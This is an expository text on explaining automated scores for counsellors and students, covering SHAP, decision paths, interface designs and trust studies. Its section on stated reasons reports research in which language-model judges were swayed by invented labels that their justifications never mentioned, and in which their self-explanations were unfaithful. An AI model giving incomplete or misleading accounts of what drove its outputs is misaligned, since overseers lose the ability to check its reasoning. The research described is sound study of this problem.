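
Suppose she did 52% of the talking, made 0.7 reflections per question and gave unrequested advice four times. The program labels her "low". To answer "Why?", it lists the conditions on the path it followed: she talked for no more than 60% of the time, made fewer than one reflection per question, and gave unrequested advice at least three times. To answer "Why not high?", it compares that path with the one that ends in "high". Both include the same result for talking time, but they differ at the second test, so the answer is that she made 0.7 reflections per question and needed at least 1.

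The advice appears in the Why answer but not in this Why Not answer. A counsellor who saw only the Why answer might cut her advice to two instances, which would raise her rating to "medium", but cutting it further could not raise her rating to "high". In a larger tree, several paths may lead to "high", and the program has to choose which to show, for example the one with the fewest unmet conditions. Certainty is calculated from the training data. If 50 training sessions had followed her path and human raters had rated 40 of them "low", the certainty would be 80%.

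A naive Bayes classifier has no path. It treats each indicator as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the weights:

ln(odds of high) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln[P(*xᵢ* | high) / P(*xᵢ* | low)]

If high and low sessions are equally common, "it sounds like" is three times as likely in a high session, and "you need to" is four times as likely in a low one, then a session with both phrases gets a log-odds score of 0 + 1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29. This equals odds of 0.75 to 1, or a 43% probability of "high". The Why answer is the list of weights, much like the running total for the E-meter. A hidden Markov model also takes time into account. For example, it can infer which stage a session has reached from what people are saying at that moment and from how often one stage follows another, so its Why answer has to include both.

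All these answers are exact, because the program takes them directly from the computation that produced the result. But they start from the indicators and don't show whether those are correct. If the software counted the client's words as the counsellor's, the tree would show the wrong talking time, and the counsellor would need the transcript to find the error.

### When nobody can read the model

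A language model has no short decision path or short list of weights that a system could show users to explain a score. Anyone with access can still answer a What If question by changing the text and running the model again, although some models give different results for identical text. Designers usually answer the other questions with a substitute for the model's own computation, such as a simpler model that imitates it around a particular case or a text that a language model writes about its score.

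SHAP, a widely used method, takes the simpler-model approach. It divides a score among the parts of the input using a formula from game theory, the *Shapley value*. For part *i* of an input with *n* parts, it is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every set of the other parts and *f* is the score the model gives to a set. In words, it is the average difference that the part makes over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a model rates a teacher's feedback at 4.0 without two particular sentences, 5.0 with only sentence A, 4.5 with only B, and 5.0 with both. A adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.75. B adds 0.5 or nothing, an average of 0.25. The two values sum to the full point. With 40 sentences there are about a trillion sets, so in practice SHAP estimates the values.

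A written reason is easier to follow than a list of Shapley values, but there is less reason to believe it. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws the distinction that most of this research relies on. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to people. For example, "You lectured the client" may be true of the session and convince the counsellor even if the score was based on something else. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), one reason to expect such cases is that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to a record of how it made the prediction.

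Having the text may also leave users worse off. *The Agony of Opacity* warns that extra information can make an output seem more valid and make people less vigilant. It cites a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explainability ran tests with people to see whether they could understand the explanations.

### Removing the evidence

Since nobody can look up the true reasons, researchers test faithfulness indirectly. If an explanation cites certain evidence, they remove that evidence and run the model again. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes this as a test of *comprehensiveness*:

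comprehensiveness = *f*(whole text) − *f*(text without the cited evidence)

Here *f* is the model's confidence in its original answer, or the score itself if the output is a number. A large drop suggests the evidence mattered. A result near zero suggests it contributed little, and a negative result suggests the model became more confident without it.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, applied the test to transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. Experts had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in 6,005 fifteen-minute segments from 1 to 7. The researchers trained eight smaller language models on these ratings and used SHAP to explain the models' scores. They also prompted nine larger general-purpose models to score the segments and, in a separate prompt, to list the ten sentences that mattered most. On average, the two methods had only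 one or two of the ten sentences in common.

Bueno and colleagues then deleted the ten sentences one at a time and rescored the segment with the same model. As a control, they deleted random sentences of similar length from six of the models' inputs.

| Model | Who or what chose the sentences | Average change per deletion | Same, random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
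| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |

For BERT large, removing all ten sentences lowered the score by about a third of a point. For Mistral Small, removing the sentences it had listed changed the score hardly more than removing random ones.

Bueno and colleagues concluded that SHAP's explanations were substantially more faithful. These figures alone don't establish that, since the average change across all the models in each group was almost the same, at 0.018 for SHAP and 0.017 for the models' own lists. Their stronger evidence comes from swapping the explanations. The smaller models' scores changed much less when the researchers removed sentences a large model had listed than when they removed SHAP's choices. But the large models had not been asked to explain the smaller ones,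 so this mainly shows that the two groups rely on different evidence.

The scores also contained little to explain. The best trained model was off by 0.96 points on average, the same as a rule that gives every segment the same middling score, and the best large model was off by 1.02. An explanation can accurately describe how a system produced a score even when the score carries almost no information about the teaching.

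Deletion has its own weakness, because a transcript with text missing no longer reads like a lesson. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that deleting even a comma can change a language model's output and argues that existing tests don't suit explanations that models write. Bueno and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing with random deletions, which show how much the score changes when the deleted text has no special importance.

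### Do language models' stated reasons match their outputs?

Other researchers alter the evidence rather than remove it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested Why Not answers by adding the information that was supposedly missing. Small open models used short profiles of several people or films to choose the one that answered a question, then explained why they had rejected a rival. If the stated reason was that a film's profile omitted the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence about the death and asked again. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

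With three models and four options, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Cases where only the fact changed it outnumbered cases where only the irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. The difference was not statistically clear when the same models had six options, or in three other models. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A similar error in assessing a counsellor would be a low score with the reason "never summarised the client's concerns" when the transcript contains a summary.

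A reason can also be accurate but omit what decided the choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly justify the choice. They attached invented labels, such as "new (2025)" to one text and "old (1950)" to the other, then swapped them. The shift below, for creative writing, is how much more often a model chose the first text when it was labeled "new" than when it was labeled "old", in percentage points.

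| Model | Shift | Justifications that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

*The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of labels, also found that the justifications never mentioned them. On factual questions, where a date could be relevant, Gemma and Qwen mentioned it about half the time, and the other four models never did. A short justification can't list everything, and all six models are now well behind the best. Still, a supervisor who checked Claude 3 Haiku's reasons for signs of bias would have found no mention of the label that largely decided the result.

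The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from a different definition of faithfulness. For Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no tasks such as judging from a patient's profile whether he has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

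gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Every model's explanations improved prediction, with gains from 11% to 37%. But in 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women and cited a principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

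Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain, which suggests some self-knowledge, but the difference was only 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 36% with its own explanations and 32% with another model's. So an outsider who sees the answer and thinks of a good reason for it can provide most of the benefit. The predictors were also language models, and people might draw different conclusions from the same explanations.

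Explanations may improve as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edit to a text would change their answer, then made the edit. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the edit changed the answer. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among smaller open models but no clear trend among the leading companies' models, so growth may help less once models are large.

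A student whose score is broken down by criterion, such as "grammar 3, vocabulary 5", will assume that the model assesses each criterion separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, tested this assumption in 25 open models as they graded answers from an English test for Taiwanese students. They recorded each model's internal activity on good essays and on copies with worsened grammar, and took the average difference as the model's "grammar direction". Adding that direction to the model's activity while it graded a worsened copy raised the score, but adding the direction for vocabulary or another criterion raised the score almost as much. The matching direction raised it by an average of 0.007 of a point more, under 2% of the effect.

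In these models, then, the criteria do not separately control the score. The models were small and lacked the further training that a commercial grader would have, but the seven that agreed best with human graders showed the same pattern. Human graders also let a general impression influence separate marks, and Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had merely reproduced that habit.

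### A readable model or a stronger one

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that designers should use models people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that always matched an opaque model could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also held that on well-structured data, simple models often predict as well as complex ones. Something similar happened with language in the lesson transcripts, where none of the 17 models had a smaller average error than a constant guess. The standards of a fixed formula also stay the same, unlike those of the essay graders Sunkavalli studied, which changed when a supplier released a new version.

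The E-meter's misreading of "not thrilled" is easy to trace, but the score is still wrong. A user who can read 600 weights may also not do so. A clinic that chose the readable measure would give its counsellors better reasons for the scores, but more of the scores would be wrong. If the stronger model is much more accurate, most counsellors would be worse off with the readable one. Designers can't know whether they face this choice until they measure the difference in accuracy on their own task.

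Some test providers combine the two. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into parts and uses a language model to rate features of each. Each rating can affect the total only through its own part, so the company can measure how much each part contributed. The company warns in its own report that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". The division makes the total intelligible, but a student still can't see why a single feature got a low rating, because that rating comes from an opaque model.

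How much this matters depends on what people do with the answer. A student who gets a doubtful reason for a comment on her draft can ignore it, or change the sentence and see whether the comment changes. A counsellor facing dismissal needs a reason that determined her score. With the decision tree, her label changes to "medium" if she shows that two of the four pieces of advice were the client's own words. If the reason was written after the score was set, she may prove it wrong without changing the score.

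## Interface designs that show what is being measured

A designer who knows which questions users will ask still has to fit the answers on a screen. At least seven designs can do this, and each requires the layers beneath the interface to pass on more than the score. The table applies these designs to the counsellor's empathy score.

| Pattern | What the counsellor sees | What the screen must receive besides the score |
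|---|---|---|
| Definition | A sentence on what "empathy" means here | The wording that the raters or the rubric used |
| Highlighting | The sentences that counted, marked in the transcript | The position and label of each indicator |
| Opening a total | The score, then its parts, then the lines behind each part | Every intermediate result, linked to the recording |
| Confidence | "3, probably between 2 and 4" | The measure's past errors, and any doubts in the layers below |
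| Test area | A transcript she can edit and score again | Access to the same version of the model |
| Detail on request | The score and a "Why?" button | Ready answers to questions she may never ask |
| Building the indicator | Menus of records, filters and calculations | The raw records, and permission to use them |

### A definition beside the score

A definition is the easiest design pattern to implement because it is only text and needs no connection to the model. Without that connection, however, the definition may not match what the software measures.

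This happened with AWA (Academic Writing Analytics), software from the University of Technology Sydney that highlights *rhetorical moves* in students' essays. These are sentences that signal what the writer is doing, such as summing up or contrasting two ideas. In *Designing Academic Writing Analytics for Civil Law Student Self-Assessment*, Knight, Buckingham Shum and colleagues defined each move in one sentence with a few examples. A civil-law lecturer on the team then marked where she agreed with the software. The others gave her no detailed instructions because students wouldn't get any either.

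She expected the label "Background" on a sentence explaining what discovery is (the exchange of documents between the parties to a case), but the software reserved that label for references to earlier work, such as "previous studies have shown". She also expected "Contrast" on a sentence that set the benefits of technology against a critic's view of it. The software applied that label only when a word for contrast was grammatically linked to a word for an idea, and this sentence had no such link. Most of the sentences she thought the software had wrongly left unlabelled were of this kind. Her reading of the definitions was reasonable, but they described the construct and not the indicator that the software used to detect it.

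A definition is safer when it describes the recorded action. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) gives the example of a student who hands in the same code twice. The record supports a label such as "resubmitted without changes", but a claim about how well the student manages her own learning would need more evidence. "Refers to earlier research" would have been a similarly modest label for AWA's "Background".

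### Highlighting the passages that counted

AWA colours the sentences it selects and bolds the words that triggered the selection, much as Springer and Whittaker coloured single words in one version of the E-meter. The highlighting is exact because AWA's rules refer to particular words. For "Contrast", it looks for a word such as "failure" or "challenge" linked to one such as "notions" or "identify". The program that applies the rules only has to return the label and the position of the words.

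AWA highlighted 32 of the 91 essay sentences that the lecturer checked, and she considered 19 of those 32 important. Many of the other 13 contained words such as "issue", "dispute" and "evidence", which often signal an argument in a research article but are ordinary vocabulary in law. When the team removed such words from the software's lists, the unwanted highlights fell from 13 to 5 and all 19 good ones remained. The team tested the change on the same text that had revealed the problem, so the improvement on new essays would probably be smaller.

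Forty students tried AWA on essays they had already handed in, and 12 answered a survey. Of the 11 who rated the feedback, three found all of it meaningful and seven found it partly meaningful. One student worked out from the highlights that AWA recognised "in conclusion" but missed summaries that began with "thus" or "evidently". Another took the unhighlighted passages in her essay as a sign that she should have been more critical there. She may have been right, but an unhighlighted passage can also contain an argument in words that aren't on the software's list. Highlighting shows only what the software counted, so students can't tell from it which arguments the software missed.

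Students also read the colours as praise. One student ran several old law essays through AWA and found that essays marked 60–70% had about as little highlighting as one marked 95%. AWA can detect whether a sentence signals a contrast, but not whether the contrast is true or relevant.

AWA's successor, AcaWriter, deals with some of these problems by adding two tabs to the highlighted text. The second tab shows messages about moves missing from the draft, and the third gives examples and shows which marking criterion each move is supposed to serve (Knight, Shibani and colleagues, 2020, *AcaWriter*). To do this, the system needs a stored list of expected moves for each type of assignment, which the researchers draw up with the teacher. In law, the criterion "critical analysis" corresponds to sentences labelled Contrast or Emphasis. A student who reads this can see that the labels are only a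 loose indicator of critical analysis, since a writer can emphasise a point without analysing it.

The best test of AcaWriter took place in a law class, where ninety students revised the same weak essay, about half of them with AcaWriter's feedback. Those with feedback rated the exercise 3.67 out of 5 for usefulness, against 2.95 for the others. A marker gave their revised essays 7.98 points on average, against 7.16, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Scores in the feedback group were about twice as spread out, so the feedback probably helped some students much more than others.

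Students in the feedback group added an average of 3.76 rhetorical moves, and the others added 1.16. AcaWriter counted the moves itself, so the figures mainly show that students learned to produce what it detects, although essays with more moves tended to get higher marks (a correlation of 0.46). Nobody in the class got the messages without the highlights, so it is impossible to tell which of the two helped.

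Students in other subjects were mostly positive too. In accounting, 66% of 302 students rated the exercise 4 or 5 out of 5, and one compared it to having a tutor check the work. Among pharmacy students writing about their clinical placements, 54 of 63 ratings were in the top three of seven points. The complaints, mostly from students in other subjects, were about what to do next. One student wrote that "it's not clear what needs improving", and another that features often appeared in the text without AcaWriter recognising them. In a small pilot with doctoral students, one got a message that the opening move was missing when she thought she had written it. She found the message useful because it made her reconsider how a reader would take the passage.

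### Opening a total down to the transcript

Highlighting works for a label on a sentence, but a score for a whole session needs links from the total to its parts and from each part to the transcript lines it came from. CORE-MI, the feedback system for counsellors, shows how far designers have got in providing these links.

According to Atkins's abstract in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference*, the team developed and tested CORE-MI on 1,825 sessions. People had coded 356 of these in detail, and the team trained the algorithms on those codes. The software analyses both the words spoken and features of the voice. Its report screen shows six measures. Some are based on counts of what the counsellor did, such as asking questions or offering reflections, while others, such as empathy and "spirit", are overall ratings.

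The team built the scoring and the report, but tracing a measure back to the transcript was only planned. It is easy to see how this would work for the counts. Suppose the report gives a counsellor 12 reflections and 24 questions, a ratio of 0.5. She opens the list of 24 questions and finds "So you're worried about your job?", which the software labelled a question because of the question mark, though she meant it as a reflection. If she is right, the ratio is 13 to 23, or 0.57. She can make this case without knowing anything about the model, as long as the system has kept its label for every line.

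The published reactions to CORE-MI don't test this idea. The scoping review *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* reports that 21 providers submitted ten-minute practice sessions and that over 80% found the tool easy to use and intended to adopt it. Counsellors have little reason to challenge a score from a ten-minute exercise. The work on CORE-MI's design also has three authors who co-founded a company in the field, so they had a commercial interest in its success.

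Another counselling tool links scores and recordings more loosely. The supervision platform in *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs* puts the recording, an automatic transcript and automated scores in one place. A counsellor or supervisor can attach a comment to a moment in the video, and the other can go straight to it. This is a good way to discuss a session, but the links show which passages people found important, which may not be the ones that lowered the score.

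A full path from score to transcript would be hard to build. Each layer would have to store timestamped intermediate results, and the clinic would have to keep recordings of clients' private conversations for as long as anyone might question the score. A transcript also can't show everything that CORE-MI uses. If a flat tone of voice lowered a rating, the counsellor would see nothing wrong in the transcript, so the path has to lead to the audio recording.

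### Showing confidence

A single number looks equally certain whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. The E-meter's average error was about 16 points, so a gauge that showed this error would display a reading of 60 as a band from 44 to 76, though the true value would sometimes fall outside it.

In *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (2011), Lim and Dey watched people use such figures. They built Laκsa, a prototype that tells friends and colleagues whether someone is free to talk. It infers this from the person's location, movement, surrounding sounds, calendar and phone settings, and from who is asking. It also answers the eight types of question they had distinguished. Lim and Dey asked twelve people to think aloud while acting out scenes around a university campus, such as looking for a book in the library, as Laκsa displayed data recorded in similar situations.

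The participants liked certainty figures for being short. One called 73% good enough because it was above 50%. Another accepted that a friend was listening to music because Laκsa gave this a certainty of 93%, and was confused to learn that the friend was in a meeting. Lim and Dey had planned that error, so it doesn't show how often a 93% figure is wrong. But the sound model was a naive Bayes classifier, whose certainty figures tend to be too high when its pieces of evidence overlap.

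In the library scene, a participant squatted to reach a low shelf and checked whether Laκsa had detected this. It showed 67% for standing and 33% for cycling, and the participant decided that squatting was a bit like both. The percentages add up to 100% because the system divides all its certainty among its available labels, which did not include squatting. Similarly, a counselling measure that had to label every remark as a question or a reflection would divide its certainty between those two labels even when the remark was a joke.

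A confidence percentage for the final score can also hide a fault in an earlier processing step. If the software couldn't tell which speaker was the counsellor, a plain warning would help her more than a confidence percentage, but the interface can show that warning only if the layer that separates the speakers reports the problem.

### A place to try changes

AcaWriter shows an editor on the left and feedback on the right. A student can change a sentence and get new feedback in about 10 to 30 seconds, according to the teachers' guide *AcaWriter* (Shibani, 2020). Some students who tried AWA had already started to experiment unprompted, varying their wording or submitting essays from different subjects. One discovered that she used recognisable summarising phrases in some faculties but not in others.

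The designer must keep the model fixed while people experiment, and should keep earlier results for comparison. Otherwise, a student who changes one word on the day of a model update will think the new word caused the update's effect.

Users also make mistakes. One of Laκsa's participants changed the place, the movement and the person asking, and expected the result to be "available". She got "unavailable" because she hadn't noticed that the calendar was still set to "work". Another wanted to test what should have happened in the library but left the place set to "office". A list of everything that differs from the real case, shown beside the result, would probably have prevented both errors.

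Lim and Dey offered this kind of test only for availability itself. They left it out for sound because nobody can sensibly decide to change the entropy of a noise. Designers of analytics face the same limit when the indicators are features that people don't consciously control. Experimenting also shows users how the score responds, which may differ from how it should respond. A student who adds "it is important to note that" and sees the sentence highlighted has learned something about the indicator but hasn't changed her argument.

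### Showing detail only on request

Lim and Dey had already simplified Laκsa's explanations before the study, but participants still found them too long. The prototype listed as many as nine reasons for a person's availability, and one participant suggested a maximum of three or four. Most participants looked at only one to three features of a movement or sound. One grew tired of asking and felt she was learning less about her friend the more she read. Lim and Dey therefore recommended a much shorter first explanation, with more detail for those who want it.

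Laκsa's explanations only help people who ask the right question. When Laκsa gave an unexpected result, asking "Why Not" would have shown which condition had failed. Several participants asked "How To" instead and had to search through all the conditions themselves. Two of them mistook the answer for a description of what was currently happening. One read that she would be shown as partly available if she was in the library, and concluded that Laκsa had correctly located her in the library, when it had placed her in an office. Others settled on the first reason they saw and ignored the rest.

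Simplifying an explanation also means leaving things out. Laκsa's designers hid several technical features of sound that they thought nobody would understand. In one of their own examples, the hidden features were among the strongest evidence for "music", so a user who opened the explanation would still miss much of the reason for the answer. An interface can leave reasons and calculations for users to open if they want them. Faults, such as a failure to separate the speakers, belong on the first screen, because a user who doesn't suspect a fault won't ask about it.

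### Letting users build the indicator

The patterns so far explain a measure that somebody else designed. The Indicator Editor, from the University of Duisburg-Essen, lets students and teachers construct their own from records of what people do on a learning platform. Joarder and Chatti (2026), in *Human-Centred Development of Indicators for Self-Service Learning Analytics*, call this transparency through exploration, as opposed to explanation. A teacher who wants to know which course materials students use most would go through these steps:

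1. Choose the records: the platform, the type of item ("materials") and the action ("accessed").
2. Filter them, for instance to three months and all enrolled students.
3. Choose a calculation, here a count of the ten most frequent items.
4. Choose a chart and decide what goes on each axis.
5. Check a preview, name the indicator and save it.

Joarder and Chatti imagine a teacher who builds two indicators, one for the total number of accesses and one for the number of students who made them. A total of 300 accesses could come from 300 students who each opened a file once or from 10 who each opened it 30 times. On a finished dashboard, someone else has already chosen which indicator to show, and a reader may never realise there was a choice.

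Thirteen students and two teachers, all with experience in data visualisation, tried the tool. Eleven of the 15 felt that being able to choose the data and settings made it transparent enough. The main difficulty was choosing a calculation, where labels such as "group by columns" confused even people who knew what they wanted.

One participant trusted the result because she had chosen every input, and said, "I know the output is correct, with no external influence." But choosing the inputs does not guarantee a correct result. If a student downloads a file once and reads it all term, the platform records one access, and no setting in the editor can change that. The tool also didn't show how the platform had collected its data or who else could see them. Joarder and Chatti acknowledged that users may find a system transparent when it is only partly so. Another participant, by contrast, said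 that trust depended first on the data and then on the settings.

A larger evaluation of a later version had mixed results. For *Usability Evaluation and Improvement of a Tool for Self-Service Learning Analytics*, Joarder, Chatti and Born (2026) held a 90-minute workshop in which 46 students built indicators and then filled in three standard questionnaires.

| Measure | Possible range | Result |
|---|---|---|
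| System Usability Scale | 0 to 100 | 76.8 |
| Efficiency | −3 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Clarity and ease of learning | −3 to 3 | −0.63 |
| Net promoter score | −100% to 100% | −28.3% |

The net promoter score is the share of people who would warmly recommend the tool (15.2%) minus the share who rated it 6 out of 10 or lower (43.5%). The usability score counts as good, yet 67% of students called the editor complicated and 58% called it confusing. Joarder and colleagues suggest that people could complete their tasks but didn't enjoy the tool enough to recommend it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that not everyone answered the usability questionnaire, since the percentages published with that score (17.2% and 13.8%) correspond to 5 and 4 people out of 29.

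The team then redesigned the editor to explain each calculation in plain language, show a table of the processed data before the user picks a chart, and offer only charts that fit the data. The workshop scores are for the earlier version, so they can't be used to judge whether the changes worked.

The redesign also includes a summary of every choice behind an indicator, which could matter most to people who didn't build it. Users can embed a finished chart in a course page, where classmates see it without having gone through the steps of building it. Unless the summary is embedded with it, the chart is no different to them from one on an ordinary dashboard.

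### Why some scores resist every pattern

The Indicator Editor is limited to simple statistics such as counts and averages, and its developers left machine learning for later. CORE-MI's users could make sense of similarly simple measures, the counts of questions and reflections, but they struggled with the overall "spirit" score.

In motivational interviewing, spirit is the attitude behind the techniques. It includes treating the client as a partner and drawing out the client's own reasons for change. A short definition doesn't help users much, because it has to use words like "partnership" that are as broad as spirit itself. Highlighting passages doesn't help much either, because the same sentence can fit the spirit or violate it depending on what came before. "What would you like to do?" can be a real invitation after ten minutes of listening, or a sign of impatience after ten minutes of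 argument. Good spirit also depends partly on what the counsellor doesn't do, and when she holds back advice, there is no passage to highlight.

The total score can't be broken down into components because it wasn't calculated from them. Human raters form an impression of a whole session and give it one score, and a model trained on those scores learns to reproduce them. Deleting a line in a test area will usually barely change the total. A confidence band would show how far the total might be from a rater's score, but not what the rater based that score on. If the counsellor built the indicator herself, she would have to use counts, so it would be another measure of questions and reflections, even if it were labelled as an overall score.

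CORE-MI's designers considered dropping the score. A number that people can't interpret gives them nothing to practise, and they may still worry about it. But a report with only the counts would make counselling look like a matter of asking fewer questions and offering more reflections, when a counsellor could get an excellent ratio of reflections to questions by mechanically repeating her client's words.

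AcaWriter's developers faced a similar choice and decided against an overall grade. Shibani describes the quality of an essay as a complex judgement that requires human expertise, and advises students to "push back" when they disagree with the feedback. One pharmacy student, however, wished the software had given a mark. For a report that a counsellor reads on her own, leaving spirit out is probably still the better choice. A supervisor can judge it after listening to the session and explain what she meant by her assessment.

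### Quotations and rubrics from language models

Language models make it tempting to keep such scores because they can rate the spirit of a session and write a fluent explanation of the rating. Designers can connect that explanation to the record in two ways.

In one design, ordinary software takes the measurements and a language model puts them into words. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* describes generative AI that turns selected indicators into explanations and suggestions suited to the situation. The system gives the model a fact, such as that a student resubmitted her work unchanged, and she can compare the advice with her own record. This fails when the text claims more than the indicator shows, for example that she has lost motivation. The design also can't produce a spirit score, because there is no indicator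 of spirit for the model to put into words.

The other way is to have the model assign the rating and require it to quote its evidence. A rating of 2 for spirit might come with the line "You need to think about your children". The system should store the quotation with its position in the transcript, so that a simple program can check that the words occur there and that the counsellor said them. This would catch invented quotations and some errors in speaker separation, but it wouldn't establish that the line affected the rating. An interface could check that with Bueno and colleagues' deletion test, and show the counsellor how much the rating changes when each quotation is removed.

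A designer can also put the rubric on the screen and let people edit it. A clinic might change "gives advice" to "gives advice without asking permission first." The system then has to save each version of the rubric with the version of the model, and rescore old sessions before anyone compares them with new ones.

An edit can appear to work for the wrong reason, because rephrasing alone can also shift a language model's results. If the clinic's ratings rise after the edit, it can't tell whether the change in meaning or the change in wording raised them. It could find out by also scoring the sessions with a paraphrase of the old rule, which takes one more run of the model. If the paraphrase moves the ratings as much as the new rule did, the clinic has no evidence that changing the rule's meaning had any effect.

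## How seeing the measure affects trust

Designers show people how a measure works to help them judge it better. Researchers have more often tested whether people trust the measure more, which is easier to ask about. *Trust* is a person's attitude to a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether the person accepts, changes or ignores the system's output. A supervisor may distrust the empathy software and still copy its scores into her reports because she has forty sessions to get through. She may also trust it in general but overrule it on a session she sat in on.

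*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Thirty-four people who could program decided whether to accept nine changes proposed to a public collection of Python code. The language model GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Each participant saw three changes with the recommendation alone, three with a list of comments as well, and three with the comments plus explanations attached to highlighted lines of code.

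| What participants saw | Trust (1 to 5) | Decisions that agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, comments and explanations in the code | 3.99 | 77% |

Average trust rose with each addition, but people agreed with the AI most often when they saw only the comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that the detailed explanations gave people more to object to. Every written remark that questioned the AI's reasoning came from the version with the most detail. All nine recommendations matched the project's actual decisions, so every disagreement counted as a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra scrutiny would have caught bad advice.

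The ranking of the two explained versions is tentative. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences were statistically clear: full explanations produced more trust than no explanation, and comments produced more agreement than no explanation. A shuffling error also paired some code changes with one version more often than with another. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) cites an experiment that found the opposite split between trust and reliance, in which people who were told why a system had recommended something accepted more recommendations but did not trust the system more.

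### A disappointing grade

Kizilcec's experiment grew out of an incident in a large university class. Each teaching assistant had graded all the homework of some students, and those with a harsh assistant noticed that their friends were getting higher grades. The instructor announced a statistical adjustment, which calmed them. Then the instructor released the original grades alongside the adjusted ones, and the students were upset again.

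The experiment recreated these three stages with 103 people on an online course in which students graded one another's essays. Each student also graded her own. She then received a final grade that software had computed from her classmates' grades, with one of three accounts of it, assigned at random:

- **No explanation** (39 students): a sentence saying that this was the grade from her peers.
- **Procedure** (34 students): a short paragraph saying that the software had adjusted the grade for her peers' bias and accuracy, using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades".
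- **Procedure and raw grades** (30 students): the same explanation, plus each classmate's grade and how the software had adjusted it.

On the same page, she answered four questions about how well she understood the computation, how fair and how accurate the process was, and how much she trusted her peers to grade her fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

An *expectation violation* is the gap between the score a person expects and the score she gets. Kizilcec treated the grade a student gave her own essay as the grade she expected, and counted her as disappointed if it was more than two points above the grade she received.

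| Mean trust (0 to 6) | No explanation | Procedure | Procedure and raw grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade disappointed | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade did not disappoint | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Without an explanation, disappointed students trusted the system 1.16 points less than the others. The gap disappeared among students who read only about the procedure, but was 1.12 points among those who also saw the raw grades. Greater disappointment was also associated with lower trust when students had no explanation (a correlation of −0.59) or saw the raw grades (−0.55), but had no detectable relation to trust when they saw only the procedure.

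Kizilcec concluded that the right amount of transparency is "not too little and not too much", but the figures support this less firmly than the wording suggests. Kizilcec's tests compared disappointed students with the others who had seen the same version, and the gap between the two groups can narrow either because disappointed students trust more or because the others trust less. Disappointed students who were shown the procedure had trust 0.70 higher than those given no explanation, but among the other students trust was 0.48 lower.

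If about half of each group was disappointed, as the published statistics suggest, the rise of 0.70 is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold of 2, and the fall from 3.72 to 2.77 is about 2.3 times its standard error. The evidence that the raw grades did harm is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the procedure helped.

Kizilcec offered two explanations for the fall in trust. The extra figures may have confused students, who reported understanding the system less well when they saw them. Or the figures may have drawn students' attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to their disappointing result. The ratings of understanding can't show which explanation is right, because they are one of the four parts of the trust score and because, as Kizilcec noted, disappointed students may protect their self-image by saying they don't understand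 a grade. A useful test would be to lay out the raw grades more clearly, which should restore trust if confusion was the cause but make little difference if students were dwelling on the result.

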